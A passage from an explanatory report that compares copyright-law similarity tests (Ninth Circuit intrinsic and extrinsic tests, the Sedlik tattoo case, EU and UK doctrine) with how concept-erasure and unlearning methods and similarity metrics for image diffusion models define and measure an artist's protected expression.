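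In the Ninth Circuit, the extrinsic test would probably produce the same answer, for the same reasons. The jury would then compare the two pictures as wholes. One is a light, whimsical cartoon and the other a dark painting, so jurors could reasonably find that their total concept and feel differs. If they did, the claim would fail, even though nobody had found a mistake in the first comparison.

The tests can also disagree in the other direction. If the model drew Lisbon in a sketchy line, with a red horizon and spiky lettering but entirely new buildings, jurors might well say it felt like Steinberg. Filtration would leave much less to compare, so a judge might dismiss the claim at the extrinsic stage. An evaluator who asked raters only for their overall impression would record the Lisbon picture as a failed edit and the night scene as a successful one.

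### The Miles Davis tattoo

The facts of *Sedlik* are close to the night-scene example. In 1989 the photographer Jeffrey Sedlik made a portrait of the trumpeter Miles Davis with his fingers at his lips in a "Shh!" gesture. Sedlik positioned Davis's fingers to suggest musical notes, arranged his hair, and chose his clothes and the lighting.

In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, offered a friend a tattoo of Davis, and he chose Sedlik's photograph as the reference. She traced a copy of it to map out the image, made a stencil and transferred the outline to his arm. She then did almost all of the tattoo as freehand shading, with the photograph beside her. Her shop advertised the result on social media as "100% exactly the same as the reference."

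Sedlik sued over the tattoo, the preparatory sketch and several social media posts. The trial judge left the question of substantial similarity to a jury, and the trial began in January 2024. The jurors inspected the tattoo on the friend's arm. Von Drachenberg testified that she had added shading and texture to the face, changed the waves in the hair to give a sense of movement, and left out the black background and some details. She also admitted that the main features were "very similar" to the photograph's.

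The jury found that the tattoo, the sketch and four posts were not substantially similar to the photograph. Four other posts showed Von Drachenberg at work with the photograph visible. She conceded that these were substantially similar, since they reproduced the photograph, but the jury found them to be fair use.

At the appeal hearing in July 2025, Judge Kim McLane Wardlaw was openly puzzled by the verdict, saying of the tattoo, "it is the same photograph, it's on a different medium" (Bloomberg Law, *Ninth Circuit Raises Doubts About Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win*, 2025). She and two colleagues still upheld the verdict on January 2, 2026, because precedent did not let them second-guess a jury's application of the intrinsic test. They did not rule on the extrinsic test, since a claimant must satisfy both.

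#### Two judges against the intrinsic test

Wardlaw and Johnstone wrote separate opinions, and each joined the other's. Both wanted to discard the intrinsic test. Wardlaw thought the court would have found infringement if it had properly filtered the protected elements from the unprotected ones.

Wardlaw's main objection was that the test conflicts with the statute. Copyright never covers concepts, yet the instructions told jurors to compare the "total concept and feel" of the works. A work's feel can also come from elements that anyone may use. She contrasted the test with *Feist*, the telephone-directory case, in which the Supreme Court did not consider an ordinary reader's impression.

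She also thought the test works poorly for comparisons between media. Jurors without training in photography or tattooing may miss similarities that an analysis would make obvious. They might almost never think that a photograph and a tattoo have the same feel, so a careful copyist could escape liability by changing the medium.

Johnstone concentrated on procedure. A defendant can win before trial by showing that the protected elements don't match, and can appeal against a finding of infringement on the same ground. A claimant nearly always needs a jury's verdict on the intrinsic test, and can't effectively appeal a wrong one. Johnstone wrote that the Ninth Circuit had never reversed a verdict of no infringement under that test. He knew of only one published opinion that upheld a claimant's win on the intrinsic test without a trial, in a case about works that were "overwhelmingly identical"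 and in the same medium.

The argument about the statute is persuasive, but it does not prove that the jury was wrong about the tattoo. The jurors gave no reasons for their verdict, so the trial judge had to assume, with no way to check, that they thought Von Drachenberg had copied only unprotected elements, such as Davis's face. Even if the verdict was right, this lack of reasons is a serious defect for anyone who wants to use the test as a standard.

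#### What the full court could decide

On June 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the January ruling and agreed to rehear the case en banc, meaning with a larger panel of judges (Bloomberg Law, *Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win to Face Full 9th Circuit Review*, 2026). The January opinions no longer have legal force, but their criticisms are still relevant. At the hearing on September 29, Sedlik's lawyer urged the judges to end the intrinsic test (Law360, *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*). Experts quoted in *US Ninth Circuit en banc review could reshape copyright intrinsic test* (Robertson, 2026) thought the court might modify or abandon the test. News outlets had reported no decision by early December 2026.

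If the judges keep the test, an evaluator who follows Ninth Circuit law will need two results for each output, one from comparing protected elements and one from lay viewers' overall impression. An output would count against the edit only if it were too similar on both. Edits that change only the mood or medium of a copied picture would therefore look more successful than they do under filtration alone.

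Abolishing the intrinsic test would make the filtered comparison decisive, and the night version of Steinberg's cover would probably count as a failure. The total number of failures might not rise, however. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, agrees that the intrinsic test needs replacing. But in Bloomberg Law's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test* (2026), he predicts that more claimants would lose without it, because jurors can now give weight to similar concepts. The effect on an unlearning score would depend on whether the model's remaining outputs mostly copy details or mood.

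The judges could also keep the jury's comparison but give jurors more legal guidance. Johnstone notes that in the greeting-card case, "total concept and feel" referred to an original combination of text, pictures and layout. The judges could restore that meaning in a new instruction and have jurors compare the protected combination. Likewise, an evaluator would show raters the target sheet before asking for their judgement.

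Any of these rulings would apply in California and the other western states of the Ninth Circuit. Courts in New York would keep their own tests, so an evaluator would still have to say which region's law a score reflects.

### How consistent the judgements are

There is little direct evidence of how consistently juries decide, because a second jury almost never decides the same case on the same evidence. Johnstone argues that different juries could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and the scholars he cites agree. This is a plausible inference from how little guidance jurors receive, but nobody has used verdicts to measure how often juries disagree.

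By the time jurors consider substantial similarity, they have usually heard how both works came about. In *Judging Similarity* (2014), the legal scholars Shyamkrishna Balganesh, Irina Manta and Tess Wilkinson-Ryan tested whether evidence about one part of a copyright claim influences the judgement of another. They asked people to rate the similarity of pairs of images and varied the background information they gave. People who learned that the second image was a copy, or that the original had taken a great deal of work, tended to rate the same images as more similar.

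Neither fact changes the pictures, so the finding suggests that two groups of jurors, or of raters in an unlearning study, could score identical outputs differently because they had been told different facts. But the finding describes an average shift in ratings and does not show how often two juries with the same information would disagree. Knowledge of copying also does not settle a verdict. The *Sedlik* jury knew that Von Drachenberg had traced the photograph and still found no substantial similarity.

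In an experiment published in 2011, Jamie Lund found that lay listeners' judgements of whether two compositions were similar depended heavily on how musicians performed them, even though the performance is not part of the written composition at issue. A similar problem could arise with images if raters respond to colour or finish when the protected expression lies in the arrangement.

In *Our Bizarre System for Proving Copyright Infringement* (2010), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley attributes such errors to how courts structure the test. Like Clark in *Arnstein*, he thinks courts use experts at the wrong stage. The rules let experts testify about whether the defendant copied, but not at the later stage, when jurors must separate protected from unprotected similarities. Lemley expects this to make juries "more likely to find infringement in dubious circumstances" (quoted in Johnstone).

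In *Sedlik*, Johnstone thought the error favoured the defendant instead. Both complaints can be right, because jurors with little guidance can give too much weight to an unprotected similarity in one case and to a trivial difference in another. If Lemley's proposed explanation is correct, a possible remedy is to give the people judging similarity an expert's account of what is protected.

### The case for a flexible standard

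Some judges consider the lack of a precise rule unavoidable. Carter quoted Learned Hand's remark that decisions about when an imitator has borrowed expression must "inevitably be ad hoc". A vague standard also lets courts adapt to the medium. They can rely on lay listeners for popular songs, consider what children would notice in a television costume, and hear from programmers about code. A fixed rule, such as a maximum percentage of matching elements, would make little sense for such different media.

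Mark Lezama, a copyright lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that *Altai*'s procedure could prevent some misuse of the intrinsic test. But he warned that a court that reduces a work to its protectable parts can miss an original arrangement of unprotected parts, the kind of arrangement the Ninth Circuit sought to protect in the greeting-card case.

This is a good argument for using different procedures for songs and software, but a weaker defence of the intrinsic test, because a rule can vary between media and still give consistent answers within each one. Flexibility also suits a judge better than an evaluator, because a judge can explain the approach taken in a single dispute, while an evaluator has to compare two versions of a model.

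### The European and British tests

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a position close to Wardlaw's in *Mio/konektra* (December 2025), which joined a Swedish dispute over dining tables with a German one over modular furniture. It held that a national court must decide whether the later object recognisably reproduces creative elements of the protected work. A shared overall impression is not relevant. The court also rejected narrower protection for less original works, so European law has no direct equivalent of the American near-identity standard.

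Under this approach, the night version of Steinberg's cover would probably infringe despite its different mood, because his invented buildings are recognisable in it. Judges can still disagree about which elements are creative and when they are recognisable, but they only have to consider particular elements.

British law prohibits copying the whole or a "substantial part" of a work, and judges assess the part by its quality more than its size. The leading case, *Designers Guild v Russell Williams* (2000), concerned two striped fabrics with scattered flowers. The trial judge found infringement. The Court of Appeal compared the designs, thought them too different and reversed the decision. The House of Lords, then the highest court, restored the trial judge's ruling. The Lords held that once a judge has found that the defendant copied certain features, the issue is whether those features form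 a substantial part of the claimant's design, not whether the two designs look alike overall.

Both systems would therefore have directed attention in *Sedlik* to the choices Von Drachenberg took from the photograph rather than the different feel of a tattoo. Professional judges can also disagree about the same pair of designs, as they did in *Designers Guild*. But their disagreement was partly about the correct legal question, and the Lords could correct the mistake because the lower courts had given reasons.

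### Repeatability of each step

No study has tested every part of the doctrine for repeatability, so the ratings below are judgements based on the cases and experiments above. They assume that the evaluator has already chosen the comparison work and the region whose law applies.

| Step | Repeatability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removing unprotected elements | Moderate | Judges explain their choices and appeal courts can correct them, but the result depends on how abstractly someone describes the work |
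| Checking whether a listed element appears in the output | Fairly high for specific elements | Two people can look for the same invented façade, though they may disagree about an altered one |
| Deciding whether the matching elements amount to too much | Low to moderate | Courts weigh importance as well as quantity and set no fixed threshold |
| Applying near-identity to a work with thin protection | Fairly high for clear cases | Few outputs come close enough to require a difficult judgement |
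| Comparing total concept and feel | Low | Jurors give no reasons, and irrelevant background information can shift ratings of similarity |

The doctrine as a whole scores poorly, mainly because its least repeatable step can decide the case. An evaluator can still use filtration and element-by-element comparison, provided they state separately how much matching is too much. A single rater's overall impression is too unstable to serve as the pass mark.

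## How unlearning methods define the concept to be removed

A court compares an output with a particular earlier work, but a developer who uses concept erasure usually starts from a name, such as "Van Gogh" or "Snoopy", and the method determines what the name covers. Researchers call the target a concept and use the word very broadly. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, define it as any meaningful unit that a model can generate. Their examples include the Eiffel Tower and freedom, and their example of a visual style is "Van Gogh's Starry Night", which is a single painting. *GrOCE* (2025) uses one procedure to erase Snoopy, Batman and the Minions, as well as concepts that nobody can own, including penguins, running and smiles.

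Xie and colleagues explain that erasure methods rest on the assumption that a model represents different concepts at least partly separately, so that editing one leaves the others mostly intact. To match copyright law, a method would also have to separate an artist's protected expression from the unprotected elements that appear alongside it, a distinction that models are not trained to make.

### Steering a model away from a name

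Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Concept Mining in Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as the first concept erasure method for these models. A diffusion model can estimate the noise in an unfinished picture with or without a text prompt, and the difference between the two estimates represents what the prompt contributes. Ordinary generation exaggerates this difference to make the picture fit the prompt. ESD trains the model to move in the opposite direction:

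ε_θ(x_t, c, t) ← ε_0(x_t, t) − η[ε_0(x_t, c, t) − ε_0(x_t, t)]

- x_t is the unfinished picture at step t of the process.
- c is the prompt to erase, such as an artist's name.
- ε_0 is the noise estimate of the original model, whose weights stay fixed. ε_0(x_t, c, t) uses the prompt, and ε_0(x_t, t) uses no prompt.
- ε_θ is the estimate of the edited model, and θ stands for the weights that training adjusts.
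- η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure.
- The arrow means that training pushes the left side towards the value on the right.

Suppose that at one point in the picture, the original model's estimate is 0.5 without the name and 0.7 with it, a difference of 0.2. With η = 1, the edited model learns to estimate 0.3 when the prompt contains the name, so the name now shifts the estimate away from the concept by as much as it used to shift it towards the concept.

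In each round of training, the edited model produces an unfinished picture for the prompt, the original model makes its two estimates, and the software adjusts the edited model towards the value in the formula. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 rounds. A larger η erases more but does more damage elsewhere. When they erased nudity, raising η from 1 to 10 raised the removal rate from 83% to 92%, but it also raised the loss of accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

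The developer supplies only the artist's name, and nobody tells the software which of the artist's choices copyright protects. The concept is whatever the original model draws differently because of the name. It extends somewhat beyond the exact words the developer supplies. When Gandikota and colleagues erased phrases such as "A famous landmark of Paris", the number of pictures showing the Eiffel Tower fell from 79 to an average of 38 out of 100, even though the prompts explicitly asked for it.

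The result also depends on which weights the developer adjusts. One version, ESD-x, changes only the layers that connect the prompt's words to parts of the picture. It removes Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt mentions him. Another version, ESD-u, changes the other layers and works regardless of the prompt. When the researchers used it to erase "Van Gogh", it also removed aspects of his style from pictures in the styles of other artists. Nobody owns what the edit removed from those pictures, because Van Gogh's paintings are out of copyright and any painter may use thick, swirling brushwork.

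#### What human raters noticed

Gandikota and colleagues tested style removal by using ESD-x to erase the styles of four modern artists and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. Thirteen participants looked at five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another picture was by the same artist.

| Picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real work by the same artist | 3.85 |
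| Imitation by the unedited model | 3.21 |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Output after erasure with ESD-x | 1.12 |

The drop from 3.21 to 1.12 is good evidence that the style had largely disappeared from outputs for prompts that named the artist, but much weaker evidence about infringement. Real works by similar artists scored almost as high as the model's imitations, so participants were responding to a resemblance that can exist between artists who work independently. The researchers also reported that they had not seen the unedited model directly copy any specific work by these artists, so there may have been little or no infringement to remove.

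### Replacing a concept with a more general one

In the method from *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023), the developer chooses what the model should draw instead of the erased concept. This replacement, called an anchor, is usually more general. In their experiments, the anchor for Snoopy is a dog, for R2D2 a robot and for a Van Gogh a painting.

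To erase a style, the software first generates 1,000 pictures from ordinary prompts about paintings, such as "a painting of olive trees". It then makes a second version of each prompt by adding "in the style of Van Gogh". After adding noise to a picture, it obtains the model's noise estimate under each prompt and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference:

w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, c_anchor, t) − ε_θ(x_t, c_target, t)‖

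c_anchor is the ordinary prompt, c_target is the version that names Van Gogh, and x_t is the noisy picture at step t. The double bars denote the size of the difference, and w_t is a weight that depends on the step. The software averages this quantity over many pictures and steps. It treats the first estimate as fixed and adjusts only the second, so the model learns to respond to c_target as if it did not mention Van Gogh.

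The concept is therefore the difference between the target and the anchor. For characters, this loosely resembles filtration. Replacing Snoopy with a dog removes what distinguishes him from other dogs and leaves the general idea of a dog. The resemblance is weaker for styles, because the difference between "a painting" and "a painting in the style of Van Gogh" includes every feature the model associates with his name, whether or not copyright could ever have protected it.

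This definition can also miss the clearest example of protected expression, a particular picture. After Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, the model still produced *The Starry Night* when they asked for it by title, because the training prompts had covered only the artist's name. This painting is out of copyright, but the same could happen with a living illustrator's best-known picture, and an evaluator who tested only prompts containing her name would record a success. Once the researchers had discovered the problem, they could fix it by erasing the title as a separate concept.

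#### Erasing a single picture

Both groups also tried to erase individual pictures. Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD on *The Starry Night* itself, which removed the painting but had little effect on Van Gogh's general style. Kumari and colleagues took eight images that the model had memorized and trained it to produce varied pictures for the same prompts. On average, the share of outputs that closely matched the memorized image fell from 60.1% to 0.3%.

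These versions are closer to copyright law because they begin with a comparison work. But they target only reproductions of the picture, which is narrower than substantial similarity. A court might also find infringement in an output like the night version of Steinberg's cover.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have made erasure faster and extended it to many concepts at once. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides the methods into three groups. Fine-tuning methods, such as ESD, continue the model's training. Closed-form methods calculate new weights directly from an equation. Inference-time methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model generates a picture.

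These technical differences often have little effect on the definition of the target. *VisualErase* (2026) observes that many existing methods redirect the model only in response to text related to the concept. The tests in recent papers follow the same pattern:

- *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), which erases up to 100 concepts at once, tests styles with the prompt "a painting in the style of" and the artist's name.
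- *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) takes "a painting by" the artist as the concept and "a painting" as the anchor.
- *ActErase* (2026) combines the titles of paintings with the artist's name. This brings particular works into the test, but because the name is always present, it would not reveal a painting that the model still reproduces from the title alone.
- *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) applies one method to styles, objects, celebrities and copyrighted characters. For its main measurements, it keeps a prompt only if all five test images from the original model contain the concept.

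The choice of artists is another problem. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) tests style removal on Picasso, Van Gogh, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio. Van Gogh, Rembrandt and Caravaggio died more than a century ago, so anyone may copy their paintings. Famous painters are convenient for comparing methods because models imitate them readily, but a method that removes Rembrandt's style may not work on that of a living illustrator with a few dozen pictures in the training data.

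A few methods use images to specify the target. Xie and colleagues describe one that needs only four real pictures of each concept, though it works less well for abstract concepts such as freedom. Four pictures give the software more information than a name, but they don't show which shared features are protected.

According to *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), some methods steer generation away from a concept and others destroy the model's ability to produce it. Models edited either way can sometimes still generate the concept, so a good score on standard prompts does not prove the concept is gone.

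### Treating a style as a direction

In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue that a style is a poor target for ordinary concept erasure. To see how much each layer contributed to erasing a concept, they transferred the edited layers into the original model one at a time. The most important layer accounted for 72% of the effect for celebrities, 26% for objects and 21% for artists' styles. Styles were thus the most spread out across layers, as the researchers claim, but styles and objects were much closer to each other than to celebrities. Erasing a style also did a larger share of its damage to distantly related concepts than erasing an object did.

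Their alternative, CAPE, looks for a style in the model's internal features, the long lists of numbers that represent parts of a picture during generation. A direction is a particular weighted combination of those numbers. To find the directions that represent Van Gogh's style, the software might compare three requests:

1. a bridge by Van Gogh (the anchor, A, which here means the user's original request);
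2. a vase by Van Gogh (the positive example, P);
3. a bridge by Monet (the negative example, N).

Features that the first two share probably reflect the style, and features that the first and third share probably reflect the bridge. CAPE looks for directions u that make this ratio large:

J(u) = uᵀ(Σ_AP Σ_PA)u / uᵀ(Σ_AA + λ Σ_AN Σ_NA)u

Each Σ is a table that records how two sets of features vary together, so Σ_AP compares the first request with the second. The top of the fraction rewards directions the two Van Goghs share. The term with Σ_AN penalises directions the two bridges share, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Σ_AA corrects for features that vary a lot anyway. The superscript T turns the column of numbers u into a row so that the multiplication produces a single number. CAPE keeps the 15 best directions and weakens them as the model draws the picture.

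Zhang and colleagues tested the removal of seven artists' styles. CAPE removed brushwork, texture and local colour while keeping the subject and composition, and about 98% of the objects named in the prompts remained recognisable. It scored best on two of four measures of style change, ESD-x scored best on a third, and another method scored best on the fourth. The ranking depended on which visual features each measure counted as style.

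Keeping the composition is useful for a user who wants the same scene without the imitated style, but it can be the wrong result for copyright. If a model had copied Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover, CAPE might remove the sketchy line and leave the invented buildings where he had put them. The edit would succeed by CAPE's definition, even though the remaining arrangement is among the strongest evidence of infringement.

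### Recognising artists with a classifier

In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) define style by whether software can recognise an artist. They argue that if a program can consistently pick out an artist's work from that of hundreds of others, the artist must have a unique style. They acknowledge that American law does not protect styles and take no position on whether it should.

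Their tool, ArtSavant, uses about 91,000 works by 372 artists from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the works, and it named the right artist for 72.8% of the rest. They counted an artist as recognisable if the classifier got at least half of that artist's test works right, and 89.3% of the artists met this threshold. The others included Jamie Wyeth and his father Andrew, whose styles the classifier could not reliably tell apart.

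The researchers then prompted three image models with the titles of real paintings and the artists' names. On average, the classifier matched the generated pictures to the intended artist for 20.2% of the 372 artists, and the researchers describe these artists as at risk of style copying. For 16 artists, including Van Gogh and Monet, it recognised more than three-quarters of the generated pictures. These figures come from simple prompts and fairly old models, such as Stable Diffusion 2.

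A second part of ArtSavant is meant to explain each match in words. It labels pictures with 260 tags and searches for combinations that only one artist uses often. It put the right artist first 61.6% of the time. Some tags describe technique, such as "impasto technique" (thickly applied paint), and others describe subject matter, such as boats, saints, flowers, ports and cityscapes. ArtSavant reports that Canaletto, an eighteenth-century painter of Venice, has a recognisable style that reappears in generated images. A match based on "cityscape", "boats" and "buildings" could identify him correctly, but a court would filter out all three because anyone may paint those subjects.

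Subject matter may also affect the main classifier, since it isn't trained to ignore what a picture shows. When the researchers replaced the artists' own titles with prompts such as a bottle in a forest "in the style of Jeff Koons", the match rate fell from about 20% to 8%. They attribute the drop to the change of prompt. Another plausible explanation is that a title often leads the model to draw the artist's usual subject, which makes the artist easier to recognise. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

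### Defining a style by a set of images

In *A Dataset and Benchmark for Copyright Infringement Unlearning from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2024) go further than ArtSavant on the law. After consulting artists and lawyers, they treat an artist's unique style as "a form of copyright that requires protection". Their dataset contains about 1,500 paintings by 100 artists, 200 portraits of people, 200 fictional characters, and 200 illustrations used with the artist's permission. For each picture, they generate a text description, use it to prompt an image model before and after unlearning, and compare both results with the original.

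Starting from particular pictures helps because each output can be compared with a specific work. But the four parts raise different legal questions. Copyright can protect a cartoon character or an illustration. American copyright does not protect style as such, and other laws give people control over their own likeness. The benchmark also scores content and style together without first removing unprotected elements, so a high score could come from a shared subject or a common technique.

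Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, define a style as a cluster of similar images. Their system, ArtBulb, judges whether someone's AI-generated pictures have a distinctive style that might deserve copyright of its own, so it was not designed to test unlearning. It converts each picture into a list of numbers and uses the distance between lists to represent visual difference. The pictures pass if they meet three conditions:

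- they are close to one another, with a typical distance of no more than 0.60;
- each is at least 0.25 away from every human-made work in the collection; and
- grouping them by appearance gives similar results to grouping them by text, with an agreement score of at least 0.50.

On images that artists and copyright experts had labelled, ArtBulb matched the experts' labels 86% of the time, compared with 80% for ArtSavant's classifier. Raising the required distance from human work from 0.25 to 0.30 reduced the share of qualifying pictures that ArtBulb found from 87% to 75%. The researchers say they derived the three criteria from legal precedents, but they justify the thresholds by the system's performance on the labelled images. American copyright law also doesn't require a work's style to be unique.

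An evaluator could adapt ArtBulb to check whether an edited model's outputs have moved outside an artist's cluster. This would measure a change in general appearance, but the night version of Steinberg's cover might fall well outside his cluster and still infringe. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proposes comparing whole sets of images statistically, which has a similar limitation. A thousand outputs could, as a group, differ clearly from an artist's work even if one of them copied a painting almost exactly.

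### Four definitions of the same artist

The table applies each definition to Steinberg. It compares what a developer would likely target for removal with the elements a court would consider in a claim over his 1976 cover.

| Definition of the concept | What counts as Steinberg | Main difference from copyright |
|---|---|---|
| A word in a prompt | Whatever the model draws differently because of his name | Includes sketchy drawing in general, and may miss the cover if the model associates it with other words |
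| A direction in an embedding (a picture's list of features) | Features that stay the same when he draws different subjects | Concentrates on line and colour, and may leave out the arrangement of the buildings |
| A class in a style classifier | Whatever distinguishes his pictures from those of other artists in the collection | May include New York as a subject, and does not ask whether an output copies a particular drawing |
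| A set of images | Pictures within a chosen distance of his | Mixes protected and free elements, and the threshold has no legal basis |

None of these definitions can replace the target sheet. A developer can still use the methods, provided the evaluator writes the sheet separately and judges the outputs against it. Otherwise the same definition determines both what the edit removes and whether it succeeded, so the test will omit any protected element that the definition leaves out.

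### Recognisable styles and protected expression

A classifier can recognise an artist from any feature that the other artists in its collection lack. If only one of them paints lighthouses, a lighthouse may be enough to identify that artist. Moayeri and colleagues warn that leaving artists who work in the same broad style out of the collection can make one artist appear more distinctive than they are. Copyright does not depend on comparisons with the other artists in a collection, and it leaves subjects and techniques free for anyone to use, even if only one person has used them.

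Artists can also own copyright in their individual paintings without having a recognisable style. About a tenth of the artists in ArtSavant were not recognisable, but this would not have affected their copyright. Jamie Wyeth, for example, keeps the rights to his pictures even when a computer confuses them with his father's.

Measuring style is still useful because a test for close copies can miss it. When Moayeri and colleagues asked a model to reproduce 1,500 works by Van Gogh, it rarely produced near-duplicates, but features of his style appeared consistently. If a developer has promised an artist to stop such imitations, a style score directly measures whether they have stopped. It can also help with a legal assessment, since the court in *Steinberg* counted style as one ingredient of expression. It makes sense to compare outputs that strongly resemble an artist's style more closely with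 particular works.

The law could also change. Moayeri and colleagues note that Adobe called in 2023 for new legal protection of artistic style. A developer who recorded style separately would not have to repeat the whole evaluation after such a change.

Moayeri and colleagues also suggest a way to make the measurement fairer to a model. They find the human artist whose work the classifier most often mistakes for the complainant's, retrain the classifier without that artist, and check how strongly it matches that artist's pictures to the complainant. The generated pictures raise a concern only if they match the complainant more strongly than the other artist's pictures do. In their tests, every set of generated pictures that the classifier had matched to an artist met this stricter condition. An evaluator could repeat the comparison after editing the model. If the generated pictures no longer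 met the condition, the remaining similarity might be no greater than that between the two human artists.

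## Scoring similarity by machine

Even with a finished target sheet, an evaluator has too many outputs to study each one as a court would, so researchers have tried to compute the similarity that a court judges. Some of their measures replace the whole comparison between two works, while others replace a single step, such as filtration.

### Distances between pictures

The simplest measure, L2 distance, adds up the squared differences between two pictures pixel by pixel and takes the square root. It recognises an exact copy, but shifting the picture slightly can make the distance large. Most newer measures compare embeddings, or lists of features, instead of pixels. What counts as close depends on how the neural network learned:

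- CLIP learns from pictures with captions. As *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (2023) explains, its training makes the embeddings of a picture and its own caption similar and those of mismatched pairs dissimilar. Pictures of the same subject therefore tend to be close, whoever made them.
- SSCD, a copy detector, learns to give a picture nearly the same embedding after an alteration such as cropping.
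- LPIPS compares a network's internal features to approximate how different two pictures look to a person.
- Style features aim to group pictures by the same artist, whatever the pictures show.

In legal terms, these distances are closest to a comparison of overall impressions, because none of them first filters out the elements that copyright doesn't protect. CLIP may place two unrelated views of Manhattan close together because they share a subject anyone may draw. Style features could flag the sketchy view of Lisbon, even though it copies none of Steinberg's buildings. A very close SSCD match is better evidence of copying in fact, since two artists are unlikely to produce near-duplicates independently.

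*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested its own system alongside several other measures. The largest test used 4,000 image pairs from the D-Rep dataset, which people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The researchers counted ratings of 4 or more as infringement. They also generated pictures of ten cartoon characters and ten artworks, and picked 30 infringing and 30 non-infringing examples for each group. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

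| Method | D-Rep | Characters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 27.4 | 51.7 | 50.0 |
| LPIPS | 26.9 | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| SSCD | 43.7 | 58.3 | 90.0 |
| PDF-Emb, a copy detector trained on other D-Rep pairs | 79.9 | 61.7 | 81.7 |
| CopyJudge | 75.7 | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| Answering "not infringing" every time | about 73 | 50 | 50 |

For each method, the researchers chose the cut-off with the best F1 score, which balances missed infringements against false alarms. L2 distance was almost no help in predicting the human ratings. Its cut-off evidently labelled almost every D-Rep pair as infringing, so the method was right only for the 27% or so that were.

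SSCD did well on artworks and poorly on characters, which fits its design as a copy detector. A copied painting usually keeps the original's composition, but a model can draw a protected character in a new pose. A copy detector alone is therefore not enough to evaluate the removal of a character such as Snoopy.

A distance also needs a cut-off, and copyright law does not supply one. Moayeri and colleagues treated a similarity below 0.75 on DINO, another image embedding, as far from a duplicate. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* instead bases its threshold on comparisons between human works. For each generated picture, it finds the most similar human-made picture in the same artistic style, then counts how often the similarity exceeds that threshold.

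This baseline partly makes up for the missing filtration, because genre conventions also make human works more similar to one another. But searching only within a style can hide copying. The search would compare the oil-paint version of Steinberg's cover with other oil paintings and never with the cartoon it copied. In an unlearning test, the evaluator already knows which work to compare against and should always include it.

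### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, limit how likely a model is to copy, without scoring individual pictures. They compare the model with a "safe" model that had no access to the work in question. The simplest safe model is a reference model retrained without that work or anything else containing its protected content.

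A model is k-near access-free if no output is more than 2^k times as likely as it would be from the safe model, whatever the prompt. Adding up the probabilities of all outputs that are substantially similar to the work gives:

p(V_C | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(V_C | x)

- C is the copyrighted work, and x is the prompt.
- V_C is the event that the output is substantially similar to C.
- p gives the probability for the model under test, and safe_C gives it for the model that never had access to C.

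If the safe model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a substantially similar picture, k = 10 sets the limit 1,024 times higher, at about one in a million. With k = 20, the limit is about one in a thousand. With k = 30, it exceeds 1, so the formula no longer restricts the probability.

Training a separate safe model for every work would cost too much, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two, with each copyrighted work in only one half, and train a model on each half. For every possible output, their basic procedure takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If each model has memorized a different picture, it gives the other model's picture almost no probability, so the combined model rarely produces either.

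They tested a variant on a collection of small photographs, to which they added many copies of two images. The variant generates pictures with an ordinary model and rejects any that is more than 2^k times as likely under that model as under either half-model. With k = 500, it rejected 3.5% of the ordinary model's pictures, and none of the 2,000 they sampled afterwards was a copy.

The researchers estimate that a safe model would reproduce one of these images pixel for pixel with a probability of about 2^−7680, so the limit on exact copies is tiny even with a factor of 2^500. They give no such estimate for the much larger set of substantially similar pictures, so the 2,000 samples are better evidence there than the formula.

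The inequality holds for any set of outputs, including whatever set a court would consider too similar, so the method doesn't need to define substantial similarity. This partly answers *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which argues that guarantees against infringement are impossible because they require a formal definition of substantial similarity, and no definition is widely accepted. Vyas and colleagues offer a guarantee without one, but it is only relative to the safe model, so someone has to judge how often that model infringes to turn the guarantee into an actual probability.

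The choice of unit also matters for style requests. Vyas and colleagues apply the limit to single works, reasoning that nobody can own a style. A model could therefore meet the limit for every Steinberg drawing and still imitate his style convincingly.

#### Objections from copyright law

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that this kind of test is both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because copyright lets later authors draw heavily on a work's ideas and facts, and sometimes on its expression. A model that had never encountered Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" would be far less likely to write 2 Live Crew's parody of it, so the procedure would tend to suppress the parody.

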